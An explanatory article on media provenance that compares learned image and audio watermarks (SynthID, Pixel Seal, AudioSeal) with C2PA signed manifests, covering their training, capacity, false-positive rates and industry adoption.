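# Combining robust learned watermarks with cryptographic signatures for AI-generated media

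## What a watermark and a signature can each prove

Media provenance is the record of where a picture, sound or video came from and what has happened to it since. Generative AI has made this record more important because people often can't tell generated media from recordings by looking or listening. Learned watermarks and digital signatures can both carry provenance. A learned watermark is an imperceptible signal that one trained neural network writes into the picture or sound and another reads back. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from some data and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The watermark usually survives the processing that media go through online, but it does not prove who added it. The signature proves who signed, but it is normally stored in metadata, the descriptive data kept in the file alongside the picture or sound,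 which is easily lost.

For example, someone might use an AI image generator to make a picture of a flooded railway station. The generator's operator signs a record of the picture's origin and embeds a watermark in the pixels. The user posts the file on a social network, which recompresses it. A second user takes a screenshot and posts it elsewhere. A third person sees the screenshot there, thinks it might be a news photograph, and asks where the picture came from.

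*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) approximates this kind of journey by shrinking an image to 75% of its resolution, saving it as a JPEG at quality 70 and enlarging it again. A casual viewer would probably see the same railway station, but the file's bytes are almost entirely different.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

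A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common SHA-256. Cox, Doërr and Furon (2006), in *Watermarking Is Not Cryptography*, give it four properties. It is easy to compute; nobody can feasibly construct data that hash to a chosen value; two inputs with the same hash are hard to find; and flipping a single bit of the input changes the output drastically. Two people whose files have the same hash can therefore be confident that the files are identical. If the hashes differ, they know that the files differ, but not whether the difference is one pixel or the whole picture.

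Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone proves nothing about origin. One remedy is a message authentication code, which uses a secret key shared by the sender and the receiver. The sender hashes the message together with the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation. This works between two parties who trust each other, but not for a picture on the open web, because anyone who wanted to check the code would need the key, and anyone with the key could make valid codes.

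A key pair removes the difficulty. The signer generates a private key $sk$, which stays secret, and a public key $pk$, which the signer publishes. For a message $m$ the signer computes

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m),$$

and anyone can run $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$, which accepts or rejects. With Ed25519, a widely used scheme, $\sigma$ takes 64 bytes however long the message is. Its security property has the forbidding name of existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack: even an attacker who can get the signer to sign messages of the attacker's choosing cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking*, rely on this property to sign audio. It rests on the presumed difficulty of a mathematical problem, computing discrete logarithms on an elliptic curve.

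A public key is a number that doesn't by itself identify its owner. To confirm that a key belongs to a particular news agency or AI company, a verifier needs a certificate, a document that a certificate authority signs to vouch that the key belongs to that organization. Web browsers use the same type of certificate, known as X.509, to check a website's identity.

### The signed manifest

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body with more than 300 participants, has specified how to package these pieces for media files. The package is called a manifest, or Content Credential, and contains assertions, a claim and a claim signature (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are individual statements about the file. In the experiments of Nemecek and colleagues, the assertions for a generated image give the action ("created"), the type of source (trained algorithmic media) and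 the software (Stable Diffusion XL). The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the signer signs the claim to produce the claim signature.

Every standard manifest must include a hard binding, an assertion that holds a hash of the file's data, excluding the bytes the manifest occupies. Suppose someone wants to retouch the railway picture and keep its manifest. If they change a pixel, the file no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. If they update the hard binding, it no longer matches the hash of it stored in the claim. If they update the claim, the signature becomes invalid, and they need the private key to make a new one.

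There remains the question of whose key it was. Version 2.3 of the specification from C2PA, dated January 2026, distinguishes three grades of manifest:

- A *well-formed* manifest follows the rules of the format.
- A *valid* manifest is also unchanged since signing, with a signature that checks out and a certificate that was in date and that its issuer had not revoked.
- A *trusted* manifest has, on top of this, a certificate that traces back to an authority the verifier accepts, for instance one on C2PA's own trust list.

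Checking that a valid signature is also trusted matters because people can issue certificates to themselves. Nemecek and colleagues used self-issued certificates in their tests, and their signatures passed the cryptographic check.

Certificates also expire, so the specification encourages signers to obtain a timestamp, in which an independent authority countersigns the signature with the date. A verifier can then confirm years later that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. Without a timestamp, the manifest stops being valid once the certificate expires or its issuer revokes it.

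None of these mechanisms checks whether the assertions are true, and C2PA states that it makes no such judgment. A signer who describes a generated picture as an edited photograph still gets a cryptographically valid manifest. The specification attributes to the signer only the assertions listed as "created", not those listed as "gathered", such as text that a user typed in.

In the railway case, the manifest does not last long enough for its accuracy to matter. When the social network recompresses the picture, its software decodes the file into pixels, discards some detail and writes a new file. C2PA designed the hard binding to match one asset and nothing derived from it, so a manifest copied into the new file would fail verification. According to C2PA's explainer, platforms that do not support the standard routinely remove or corrupt manifests. *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* (Collomosse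 and Parsons, 2024) reported that every social media site did so at the time of writing. A cooperative platform could instead sign a new manifest for its smaller copy and list the original as an "ingredient", the standard's word for a source file. That would preserve the history on the platform's own page, but the screenshot would still lose it, because the phone builds a new file from the pixels on its display without the old metadata.

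The third person now has a picture without a manifest and can conclude nothing from the missing manifest, because many pictures never had one. A manifest with a failed hash would not help much more, because harmless recompression and malicious retouching make the hash fail in the same way.

### The learned watermark

The watermark in the same picture is much more likely to survive editing and copying. An embedder network takes the picture and a string of bits, the payload, and produces a faint pattern that the software blends into the pixels. An extractor network recovers the bits from the marked picture without the original. Developers train the two networks together on pictures they have compressed, resized and otherwise damaged, so that the payload ends up in features that survive such treatment. Because the mark is part of the pixels, stripping the metadata doesn't remove it, and a screenshot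 copies it.

If the extractor returns the code of the generator's operator, the third person has learned only that somebody ran the embedder, or something that imitates it, with that code as the payload. The calculation doesn't use a private key that only the operator holds. Anyone who has the embedder can usually write any payload into any picture, including a real photograph of a flood, and the extractor will read it like any other mark. Yang and colleagues conclude that a hidden channel by itself does not provide non-repudiation, the property that a signer cannot later deny having signed.

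An operator can keep the embedder on its own servers, which limits who can make marks and may be enough for a company that checks only its own output. This is harder to combine with public checking. Collomosse and Parsons note that watermarks are usually protected by encryption, so that only those who know a shared secret can write or read them, and that a watermark meant to be readable in anybody's browser can't rely on such a secret. They also expect attackers to run their own code against a public decoder until they can insert marks that it accepts. Much as with the message authentication code above, giving people a way to check marks can then give them a way to make them.

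The obvious fix is to put a digital signature in the watermark's payload, but the payload is too small. Yang and colleagues put the capacity of learned audio watermarks at 16 to 40 bits, and Collomosse and Parsons put that of image watermarks at a few hundred. An Ed25519 signature needs 512 bits, plus more for the message it signs and any redundancy to protect it from damage. A short payload can hold an identifier instead, which somebody must then look up in a registry, a database that maps identifiers to records.

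### Forgery and erasure

Cox and colleagues warned in a 2006 paper against drawing conclusions from the superficial resemblance between watermarking and cryptography, which both involve keys, hidden messages and adversaries. In their account, watermarking is a form of communication that has to get bits across an *unreliable* channel, where noise may flip some of them. Cryptography protects bits on an *insecure* channel, where an adversary may read or alter them, and it often assumes that the bits otherwise arrive exactly as sent. A signature fails to verify if even one bit is wrong, so anyone sending one through a watermark has to add an error-correcting code, which is redundancy that lets the decoder repair a limited number of errors.

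In spread-spectrum watermarking, a method that long predates neural embedders, the key is a secret sequence of $n$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$, which the embedder adds to the signal. An attacker guessing an $n$-bit cryptographic key has to get every bit right, out of $2^n$ possibilities. An attacker who wants to remove the watermark needs only a sequence that has a correlation of about 0.4 with the secret one, and Cox and colleagues calculate that this reduces the search to roughly $2^{0.12n}$ guesses. For $n = 256$, that is about 1.8 billion guesses, while the number of possible cryptographic keys has 78 digits. These figures don't apply precisely to neural embedders, but I would expect the underlying reason to carry over, since an approximate guess can be good enough to remove a watermark.

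The paper sorts attacks on watermarks into unauthorized embedding, unauthorized decoding and unauthorized removal. Two of these matter for provenance. *Forgery* means making media that verify as coming from a signer who never signed them. *Erasure* means changing marked media so that nobody can read or verify the mark. A signature addresses forgery. For removal, Cox and colleagues write, "there is no cryptographic solution", and Yang and colleagues accept the same limit for their signed audio, where erasure is always possible with some loss of quality. An attacker can erase the mark without breaking the signature, because the attacker only needs verification to fail.

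Whether removal or forgery is the more pressing threat depends on what the mark is for. A person who wants to pass off the generated railway picture as news has reason to remove the operator's mark but no use for a forged signature. To circulate a fake under a news agency's name, however, someone would need to forge the agency's signature. Signatures are therefore better at vouching for authentic photographs than at keeping a label on synthetic ones, and a combined system relies on its watermark for the second task.

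The guarantee is limited even against forgery. Yang and colleagues define forgery as producing a valid signature for a message that the legitimate key never signed. Copying an existing signed payload into a different picture does not count, and keeping the key secret does not prevent it unless the signature also covers a description of the picture. Cox and colleagues had already sketched such an arrangement. The signer computes a signature over the seven most significant bits of each pixel and hides it in the eighth, so that hiding it does not change the bits it covers. Ordinary lossy compression would destroy the hidden signature.

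### What each layer contributes

Cox and colleagues recommend keeping the two technologies in separate layers, using the watermark to deliver bits and cryptography to protect their integrity and authenticity. The table compares a learned watermark alone with a signed manifest alone.

| | Learned watermark | Signed manifest with hard binding |
|---|---|---|
| Survival after compression | Usually | No; the hash no longer matches, and platforms often drop the manifest |
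| Proof of the signer | No | Yes, if the certificate traces back to a trusted authority |
| Detection of changes | No; the design tolerates them | Yes, to the last bit, with harmless and harmful changes treated alike |
| Checking by outsiders | Only with a public extractor or detection service | Yes, with the public key and a trust list |
| Checking offline | A local extractor can read the bits; finding out what they mean often takes a registry | Yes, if the manifest is still in the file and the verifier has a trust list stored |

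Deliberate removal has no row because neither layer prevents it, although deleting metadata takes seconds and scrubbing a good watermark takes some work.

Engineers have combined watermarks and signatures in three ways. In the *side by side* design, a file carries a signed manifest and an independent watermark, and a verifier can check either or both. In the *watermark as pointer* design, the watermark carries an identifier that the verifier uses to fetch the signed manifest from a registry if the file has lost its own copy. In the *signature inside the media* design, the signer embeds the whole signature and the message it covers in the picture or sound, so anyone with the public key can check it offline.

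## How a learned watermark survives compression

Each of these designs needs a mark in the pixels or sound that software can still read after a social network recompresses the file. Engineers once designed such marks by hand, for example by choosing which frequencies of an image to alter. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) traces the joint training of embedder and extractor to HiDDeN, a system from 2018. Almost every learned watermark since has used some version of HiDDeN's training method.

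### Training the two networks

The clearest general account comes from a doctoral thesis by Fernandez (2025), *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*. A training step starts with an ordinary image $x$ and a random message $m$ of, say, 256 bits. The embedder combines the message with its own internal description of the image and outputs a residual $w$, a faint pattern of the same size as the image. Adding the residual gives the marked image:

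$$x_w = x + \alpha w, \qquad w = \mathrm{Emb}(x, m),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the mark.

The training software then damages the marked image with a randomly chosen operation, such as JPEG compression, cropping, rotation or a brightness change. The extractor receives only the damaged copy. For each bit $k$, it outputs a number $\tilde m_k$ between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.5 counts as a 1.

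Two penalties, or losses, guide the training. The message loss is usually the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{msg}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[m_k \log \tilde m_k + (1-m_k)\log(1-\tilde m_k)\big],$$

which is small when the extractor is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. The invisibility loss penalizes differences between $x_w$ and $x$. It can be as simple as the mean squared difference between pixels, or it can come from a discriminator, a third network that learns to tell marked images from unmarked ones. The optimizer adjusts the embedder and the extractor to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

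The message error has to travel back through the damage to reach the embedder. If JPEG keeps destroying bits that the embedder puts in fine texture, training shifts the mark towards patterns that JPEG leaves alone. Unfortunately, JPEG works by rounding numbers, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the optimizer gets no hint about which way to move. A common solution is the straight-through estimator:

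$$\tilde x_w = x_w + \mathrm{nograd}\big(T(x_w) - x_w\big).$$

Here $T$ is the real compression, and "nograd" means that the optimizer treats the bracket as a constant. The extractor therefore receives a compressed image, while the correction passes back to the embedder as if compression had changed nothing. This is crude, but Fernandez finds that it often works at least as well as a smooth imitation of JPEG.

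Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, tested a design without this feedback. They froze the embedder and trained only the extractor on images that had been through compression software. Extraction got worse, even at the compression settings used in training. They attribute this to damage done before extraction begins, which a better extractor can't undo. Joint training avoids the problem because the embedder can learn to put the mark somewhere else.

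### Marks made during generation

An embedder of this kind adds the mark to a finished image, which researchers call post-hoc watermarking. The alternative is to build the mark into the generator. A diffusion model makes an image by gradually removing noise from a random starting pattern. Two well-known methods, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, hide the mark in this process, so the finished image already contains it.

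This can leave image quality untouched, since there is no residual to add. Some of these marks also withstand rotation and cropping because of the geometry of the hidden pattern. But Bistroń and Piotrowski note that the most geometrically robust methods carry no message. They show only that a mark is present, so they can't supply the identifier a signing layer needs. Reading the mark can also require running the diffusion process backwards, which is slow. A mark built into one generator doesn't carry over to other generators or to camera photographs.

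Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in their survey, *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, that post-hoc watermarks are more fragile than those made during generation, especially under geometric changes. That was a fair criticism of older methods, but it is hard to reconcile with the test results below. They also list Google's SynthID as a watermark made during generation, whereas Google DeepMind's paper describes the image version as post-hoc.

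### SynthID-Image, Pixel Seal and AudioSeal

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) trains its watermark to minimize reading errors, averaged over images, messages and random transformations, while keeping the perceptual distance between the original and marked images below a fixed limit. The team chose post-hoc marking so that one watermark could cover all of Google's image generators. It also trained detection and message reading as separate problems. One decoder output scores whether a mark is present, and others give the payload bits.

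The published results are for SynthID-O, a variant available to partners that embeds a 136-bit payload in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Gowal and colleagues tested it on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of editing, using a detection threshold that flagged 0.1% of unmarked images under the harshest edits. SynthID-O detected 99.98% of marked images when the strength of each edit was random and 99.72% when every edit was at its most severe. The best competing method detected 90.62% and 83.37%. The payload was slightly less robust, with a bit accuracy of 99.59% at random strengths and 89.46% under the harshest combinations of edits, where about 14 of the 136 bits were wrong.

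Google's comparison does not include *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), which Meta published two months later. Nemecek and colleagues used this 256-bit watermark in their experiments. The embedder computes a residual from a copy of the picture shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, and the software enlarges that residual to the picture's original size. The software then multiplies the residual by a map of where people are least likely to notice a change, which puts most of the mark along edges and little of it in clear sky.

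Pixel Seal has no pixel-difference loss because Souček and colleagues found that such losses can be low even for marks that people see easily. They relied on a discriminator alone to keep the mark invisible. The order of training then mattered, because the easiest way to fool a discriminator is to add no mark. They therefore began with a strong, visible mark and only the message loss. Once the extractor could read the message, they switched on the discriminator and gradually reduced the strength $\alpha$ from 1.0 to 0.2. When they used the final strength or the discriminator from the start, bit accuracy stayed at 50% and they gave up after 100 epochs of training.

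On 1,000 generated images, Pixel Seal's bit accuracy was 98% after compression, 95% after geometric edits, and 91% after a combination of a brightness change, a crop to half the area and JPEG at quality 40. MBRS, an older 256-bit method, kept almost every bit correct after compression alone, but its accuracy after geometric edits was 52%, barely above chance. A mark that survives JPEG can therefore be useless once the picture is cropped. On video, with H.264 compression in place of JPEG, Pixel Seal's accuracy in the combined test fell to about 70%.

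For sound, the main example is AudioSeal, which San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) describe in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*. Its generator takes a waveform and produces a second, quiet waveform to add to it. Training distorts the watermarked audio with filters, noise, echo, speed changes and MP3 compression, using the same straight-through trick for MP3. To keep the watermark inaudible, a loudness loss compares its loudness with that of the original audio in each short time window and frequency band. This exploits auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one at the same time and pitch.

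AudioSeal's detector scores every sample of the sound, 16,000 times a second, and gives values for each of 16 message bits. During training, the software replaces random stretches of the marked sound with the unmarked original, silence or another recording, so the detector learns where a mark begins and ends. In tests, it told marked from unmarked clips perfectly after MP3 and AAC compression. It was right 98% of the time after EnCodec, a neural codec that rebuilds the sound from a compact code, while an earlier method called WavMark did no better than guessing. AudioSeal's accuracy fell to 61% after a high-pass filter, which removes low frequencies. These figures are somewhat optimistic because San Roman and colleagues chose the best threshold for each edit separately. As Gowal and colleagues point out, a deployed detector has to use one threshold for all audio.

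### The cost of more bits

Making a mark stronger usually makes it more robust but also easier to see. Souček and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying how much the discriminator magnifies the residual. A fainter version of Pixel Seal raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) from 47.0 to 50.1 decibels, but its bit accuracy in the combined test fell from 94% to 86%. A higher PSNR means the pixels have changed less; at 48 decibels, the typical change is about one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. However, PSNR does not reliably predict what people notice. The first version of Video Seal, Pixel Seal's predecessor, had the highest PSNR in the comparison, 53.7 decibels, but its small blotches were plain to see.

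Adding bits makes the trade-off worse, because each bit gets a smaller share of the image. Bistroń and Piotrowski studied this for designs that divide the image into a grid of blocks and write part of the payload in each, with total payloads of 64 to 16,384 bits. If the image is 512 pixels square and each block holds one bit, a 64-bit payload gives blocks 64 pixels wide, while a 16,384-bit payload gives blocks only 4 pixels wide, smaller than the 8-pixel blocks in which JPEG does its rounding.

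The effect of smaller blocks depends on the type of damage. Smaller blocks put the mark in finer detail, and JPEG discards faint, fine detail first. They also tolerate less displacement, so a slight shift makes the extractor read the neighboring bit. Resynthesis by a generative model replaces the signal that carries the mark instead of weakening it, so block size is no longer the deciding factor. Bistroń and Piotrowski conclude that capacity isn't itself the limit but makes these other limits matter more. They measured block grids with a frozen embedder, so their numbers don't transfer to Pixel Seal or SynthID, which spread their payloads differently. The argument about fine detail probably does apply to those systems, since JPEG discards fine detail regardless of which watermark it carries.

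Comparing marks of different lengths requires a common unit. A formula in *Video Seal* (2024) estimates how many bits an ideal error-correcting code could get through, given a payload of $n$ bits and a bit accuracy of $p$:

$$C = n\big[1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big].$$

$C$ equals $n$ when every bit is read correctly and 0 when only half are, because the readings are then no better than guesses. In the combined test on generated images, Pixel Seal's 256 bits were read with 91% accuracy, which gives about 144 usable bits. Microsoft's InvisMark was more accurate, at 94%, but the tested version had only 94 free bits, which gives about 63 usable bits.

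Gesny and Giboulot measured the same quantity per payload bit on 10,000 images. TrustMark is a 100-bit watermark from Adobe.

| Usable capacity per payload bit | Pixel Seal | Video Seal | TrustMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| JPEG at quality 50 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Contrast doubled | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Cropping | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *InvisMark*, also tested a longer, 256-bit watermark, with over 97% bit accuracy across a range of edits. At 97%, about eight of the 256 bits are wrong. If errors were independent, the whole string would come out right only once in about 2,400 attempts. So the team used 128 of the bits for an identifier and the rest for an error-correcting code. In an earlier version of the paper, *InvisMark* (2024), they report recovering the complete identifier every time after many of the edits, and over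 90% of the time after the hardest ones.

A watermark's measured robustness depends on which edits the testers choose. Gowal and colleagues tested the publicly released 100-bit InvisMark on their own set of 30 transformations and found an average bit accuracy of 79%, but only 57% for combinations of edits. Meta's combined test, which gave 94%, used a different mix. Learned watermarks are most robust to the kinds of damage included in their training, and those kinds differ between laboratories.

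Chunky Seal, an enlarged version of Video Seal, has the longest payload of these systems at 1,024 bits. *We Can Hide More Bits* (Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), which introduced it, first calculates how much an image could hold in principle. Every possible message needs its own version of the image, so the capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinct images that look close enough to the original. For a color image of 256 by 256 pixels, that is roughly 500,000 bits at a PSNR of 45 decibels. Robustness lowers the capacity because the versions must remain distinct after editing. The paper's most pessimistic calculation still leaves about 26,000 bits under a simplified form of JPEG and 904 under the most severe crop.

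These bounds cover one edit at a time, but a real watermark must survive all of them, so the researchers checked whether practical difficulties explained the gap. They retrained Video Seal on the easiest task they could devise, hiding bits in a single plain gray image with no edits. It learned to hide 512 bits but failed at 1,024. A far simpler network with one layer on each side reached 2,048, and a hand-written scheme stored 456,509. The gap was therefore at least partly due to Video Seal's design. Chunky Seal reaches 1,024 bits on real images, with image quality and robustness similar to Video Seal's, mainly because it is bigger.

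Gesny and Giboulot think that making the networks larger is the wrong way to raise capacity. In their analysis, current extractors treat each element of the payload as a 0 or 1, so each element carries at most one bit, however clean the signal is, and much of the extractor's internal output is redundant. They raised the capacity from 256 to 656 bits by reorganizing how the message enters and leaves the networks, without changing the architecture. Both teams agree that capacity is not fundamentally limited to a few hundred bits.

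### The chance of a false detection

An extractor always returns bits, even from a picture nobody has marked. To use a payload for detection, the operator embeds a fixed code and accepts a picture if enough bits match. If each bit from an unmarked picture is a fair and independent coin flip, the chance of at least $t$ matches out of $n$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{k=t}^{n}\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 256 bits and a threshold of 0.75, the operator requires 192 matching bits. An unmarked picture matches 128 on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so 192 is eight standard deviations above the mean. The probability that an unmarked picture reaches the threshold is about $2.45 \times 10^{-16}$, or one false detection in four million billion pictures. A payload this long can therefore have 64 wrong bits and still provide strong evidence of the mark.

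A 16-bit message has no such margin. An unmarked clip has a one in 65,536 chance of exactly matching a given code, which would mean about 15,000 false matches a day on a platform handling a billion clips daily. Allowing one wrong bit raises the chance to about one in 3,900. If the operator has issued a thousand codes and accepts any of them, about 1.5% of unmarked clips will match one exactly. That's why AudioSeal needs a separate detection score. The detector first checks whether the clip has a mark, and only then uses the 16 bits to identify whose mark it is.

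The second step still produces errors. With 10,000 codes in use and clips edited in a range of ways, AudioSeal correctly attributed 56% of all clips and misattributed 12% of those in which it detected a mark. If the codes are random, about nine in ten differ from another valid code by only one bit.

Each extra attempt to match a watermark also adds a chance of a false positive. In *Made to Measure*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) combine several watermarks and try several ways of reading each picture, so they divide the permitted false-positive rate by the number of attempts. For a 100-bit code and a limit of one in a million, a single reading needs at least 74 matching bits. With ten readings, the threshold for each rises to 76.

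This arithmetic depends on the coin flips being fair and independent, and Gowal and colleagues warn that real extractor outputs usually aren't. An extractor may favor certain values on unmarked pictures. If it returned 0 for 60% of bits and the operator had chosen a code of all zeros, the chance of reaching 192 matches would be about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, more than a billion times higher than before. Dependence between bits can raise the chance even more. If the bits were fair but came in groups of four that always agreed, there would be only 64 separate coin flips, and the same code would match about once in 26,000 pictures.

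Choosing the code at random helps, because the false-positive rate averaged over all possible codes is then $2.45 \times 10^{-16}$, whatever the extractor's biases. But an operator who uses one code for years may have drawn one with a higher rate. The formula is best treated as a design estimate, which the operator still has to check on unmarked images.

### Exact bits for the signing layer

Detection can tolerate some wrong bits, but a signing layer needs a pointer that is exactly correct after error correction, because a registry lookup with one wrong bit finds the wrong record or none. The pointer can be short, though. AudioSeal's 16 bits can distinguish services or model versions but are too few to number individual recordings. InvisMark's 128-bit identifier can give every image its own record.

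Embedding a full Ed25519 signature in the watermark takes 512 bits, twice Pixel Seal's entire payload. Chunky Seal could in theory carry the signature if at least 89% of its 1,024 bits were read correctly and the error-correcting code were ideal. Practical codes need higher accuracy than that, and higher still if the watermark also carries the signed message.

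## A watermark and a signed manifest side by side

The simplest combination puts both layers on one file without linking them. In the railway example, the generator's software makes the picture, the embedder adds the watermark to its pixels, and the software saves the result as a file. The operator then hashes that file, puts the hash in a manifest and signs the manifest.

The operator has to embed the watermark before signing, because embedding changes pixels throughout the picture. If the operator signed first, the hash in the manifest would no longer match the file, and a verifier would reject a picture that nobody had tampered with. The same happens if a social network later adds its own watermark to every upload. Signing doesn't damage the watermark, because it only adds metadata. When Nemecek and colleagues attached manifests to 500 watermarked images, the average bit accuracy was 0.999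 both before and after signing.

The operator embeds the watermark before signing the file. The signature therefore covers the watermarked pixels, and nobody can alter the watermark in the signed file without invalidating the manifest. The watermark can't contain the signature because the signature doesn't exist yet, but an operator could choose an identifier in advance and embed that, which is the basis of the pointer design. In the side-by-side design, the watermark typically identifies only the company whose AI processed the picture, so a screenshot contains nothing that leads back to the manifest.

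### What a verifier can conclude

A verifier checks the manifest and the watermark separately. Nemecek and colleagues name the four possible outcomes:

| Manifest | AI watermark | Their name | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Found | Dual Signal | Who signed the file and how they described it, plus evidence that AI was involved; the two may agree or conflict |
| Valid | Not found | Authenticated Content | Who signed the file and how they described it |
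| Missing or invalid | Found | Fragile Provenance | An AI tool probably made or edited the picture, with no signed details |
| Missing or invalid | Not found | Silent Zone | Nothing about the picture's origin |

When both layers are present and agree, the watermark adds little certainty, because a trusted manifest with a matching hash already proves that the operator signed exactly this file. The watermark matters more for copies that have lost their manifest. As a hypothetical example, if 10% of a picture's copies online keep a valid manifest, 95% keep a readable watermark, and the two losses are independent, then 95.5% of copies have at least one layer. With figures like these, the watermark provides nearly all the coverage, and the manifest provides detail for the few copies that keep it.

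A verifier that labels a picture as AI-generated when either check succeeds will give a false positive whenever either check does. A digital signature is so unlikely to match by accident that the combined false positive rate is practically the same as the watermark's.

If the watermark is missing but the generator's manifest is valid, the hard binding shows that the pixels are the ones the operator signed, so later compression can't have removed the watermark. Either the operator never embedded one, perhaps because the picture came from an older model, or the extractor failed on an undamaged picture. The sample response in OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, shows this combination, a trusted OpenAI manifest and no SynthID watermark, without explaining it. If the valid manifest comes from a camera instead, no AI watermark is expected.

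After the screenshot, the third person in the railway example would see the opposite combination, a watermark without a manifest. This can also happen with fewer steps in between. In iGeeksBlog's *I tested OpenAI's image verification tool with ChatGPT and Gemini images*, OpenAI's checker found the watermark in an uploaded ChatGPT portrait but no Content Credentials.

Finding neither a watermark nor a signed manifest proves very little. The picture may come from a model that doesn't mark its output or from a time before marking began, or someone may have stripped the metadata and damaged the watermark. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the help page for its Gemini app, is misleading on this point. It says that a missing SynthID watermark means Google's AI did not create or edit the image, but it later says that many alterations can make the watermark undetectable, so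 a missing watermark doesn't justify that conclusion.

### Companies that mark their output

Google both signs and watermarks its generated images. According to Google Cloud's customer guide *Content Credentials*, the company automatically signs everything customers create or modify with certain models, including Gemini's image models and the video generator Veo. It has also embedded SynthID watermarks in generated media since 2023.

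OpenAI began adding manifests to DALL·E 3 images in 2024. It adopted the SynthID watermark for images on May 19, 2026, through a partnership with Google. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents the watermark as a backup for lost metadata. OpenAI added watermarks to generated audio on July 31.

Even at OpenAI, only images have both a watermark and a signed manifest. OpenAI lists only a SynthID watermark for audio and only a manifest for PDF files. Coverage also depends on how customers reach the model. Microsoft distributes OpenAI models through its Azure cloud service, where watermarking varies by model and type of media.

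Apple is the most recent large adopter. It announced in June that photos adjusted with Apple Intelligence, its collection of AI features, would include a hidden SynthID watermark (Apple, 2026). Chawake (2026) reported on October 27, in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images*, that the feature had shipped in iOS 27.2. According to WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026), Apple marks every picture from its Image Playground generator. In the Photos app, extending a picture beyond its edges or shifting its perspective adds the watermark, while the Clean Up tool adds it only for larger changes. WinFuture reports that Apple also uses Content Credentials.

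Under Apple's policy, a real photograph with an artificially extended strip of sky can have the same kind of watermark as a picture that a model generated from scratch. Google's detector doesn't distinguish them, so a positive result doesn't show whether a model generated the whole picture or only part of it.

Nvidia adopted SynthID in 2025, according to Beebom Gadgets' *Google SynthID and C2PA verification coming to Search and Chrome* (2026). Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, have joined OpenAI in adopting it in 2026. SynthID supplies only the watermark, so each company still has to arrange its own signed manifests.

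Outside this group, marking is much less common. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey of AI image generators by Rijsbosch and colleagues, reporting that 38% had adequate watermarking and only 18% used C2PA-style labeling. The survey predates the adoptions of 2026, and it counts generators rather than pictures, so a little-known service counts as much as Google. A few companies could mark most generated pictures while most generators mark none, which would still leave many options for someone who wants an unmarked fake.

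### Who can check the marks

For a long time, people had to guess which company had made a picture before they could choose a checker. Google added SynthID checks for images to its Gemini app in November 2025 (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*), but these covered only Google's own output, just as OpenAI's checker covered only OpenAI's.

On October 7, 2026, Google opened SynthID Detector to the public. The free website had previously been limited to journalists, researchers and other selected testers. The launch announcement, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026), describes it as covering Google and its industry partners. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) lists those partners as OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to come "soon". The site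 accepts images, video and audio, and for video and audio it shows which segments contain a mark it has detected.

By then Google had watermarked more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio. Tarre (2026) reported in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* that the figures in May had been 100 billion and 60,000 years. That is an increase of over half a billion images and videos a day. People made about one million checks a day through Google Search, Gemini and the Chrome browser, or roughly one for every 500 newly marked items. Most marked images therefore probably never go through a checker, unless a platform runs one for its users.

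The website's terms prevent platforms from using it that way. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports daily limits and a ban on bulk checking by software. Google deletes uploads after the check but keeps a short record of each for 24 hours. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) quotes a Google representative as saying there was no other way to get access.

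Rate limits are justified because attackers could otherwise use a public checker to practice removing or forging marks. OpenAI forbids using repeated queries to reverse-engineer or remove a watermark. But rate limits also restrict legitimate users, such as a newsroom with a thousand pictures to check after a disaster, so OpenAI offers higher limits by application for fact-checking, research and regulatory oversight. It does not offer them for general commercial uses such as fraud prevention.

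The main checkers also differ in which layers they read:

| Checker | Watermarks covered | Reads signed manifests | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao | No | Sign-in, daily limits, no bulk checks |
| Gemini app | Google | Yes | Sign-in, about 10 images in 24 hours |
| OpenAI's website and developer service | OpenAI | Yes, but a positive result requires an OpenAI manifest | Usage limits on the developer service, higher by application |
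| Content Credentials Verify | None | Yes | Public website |

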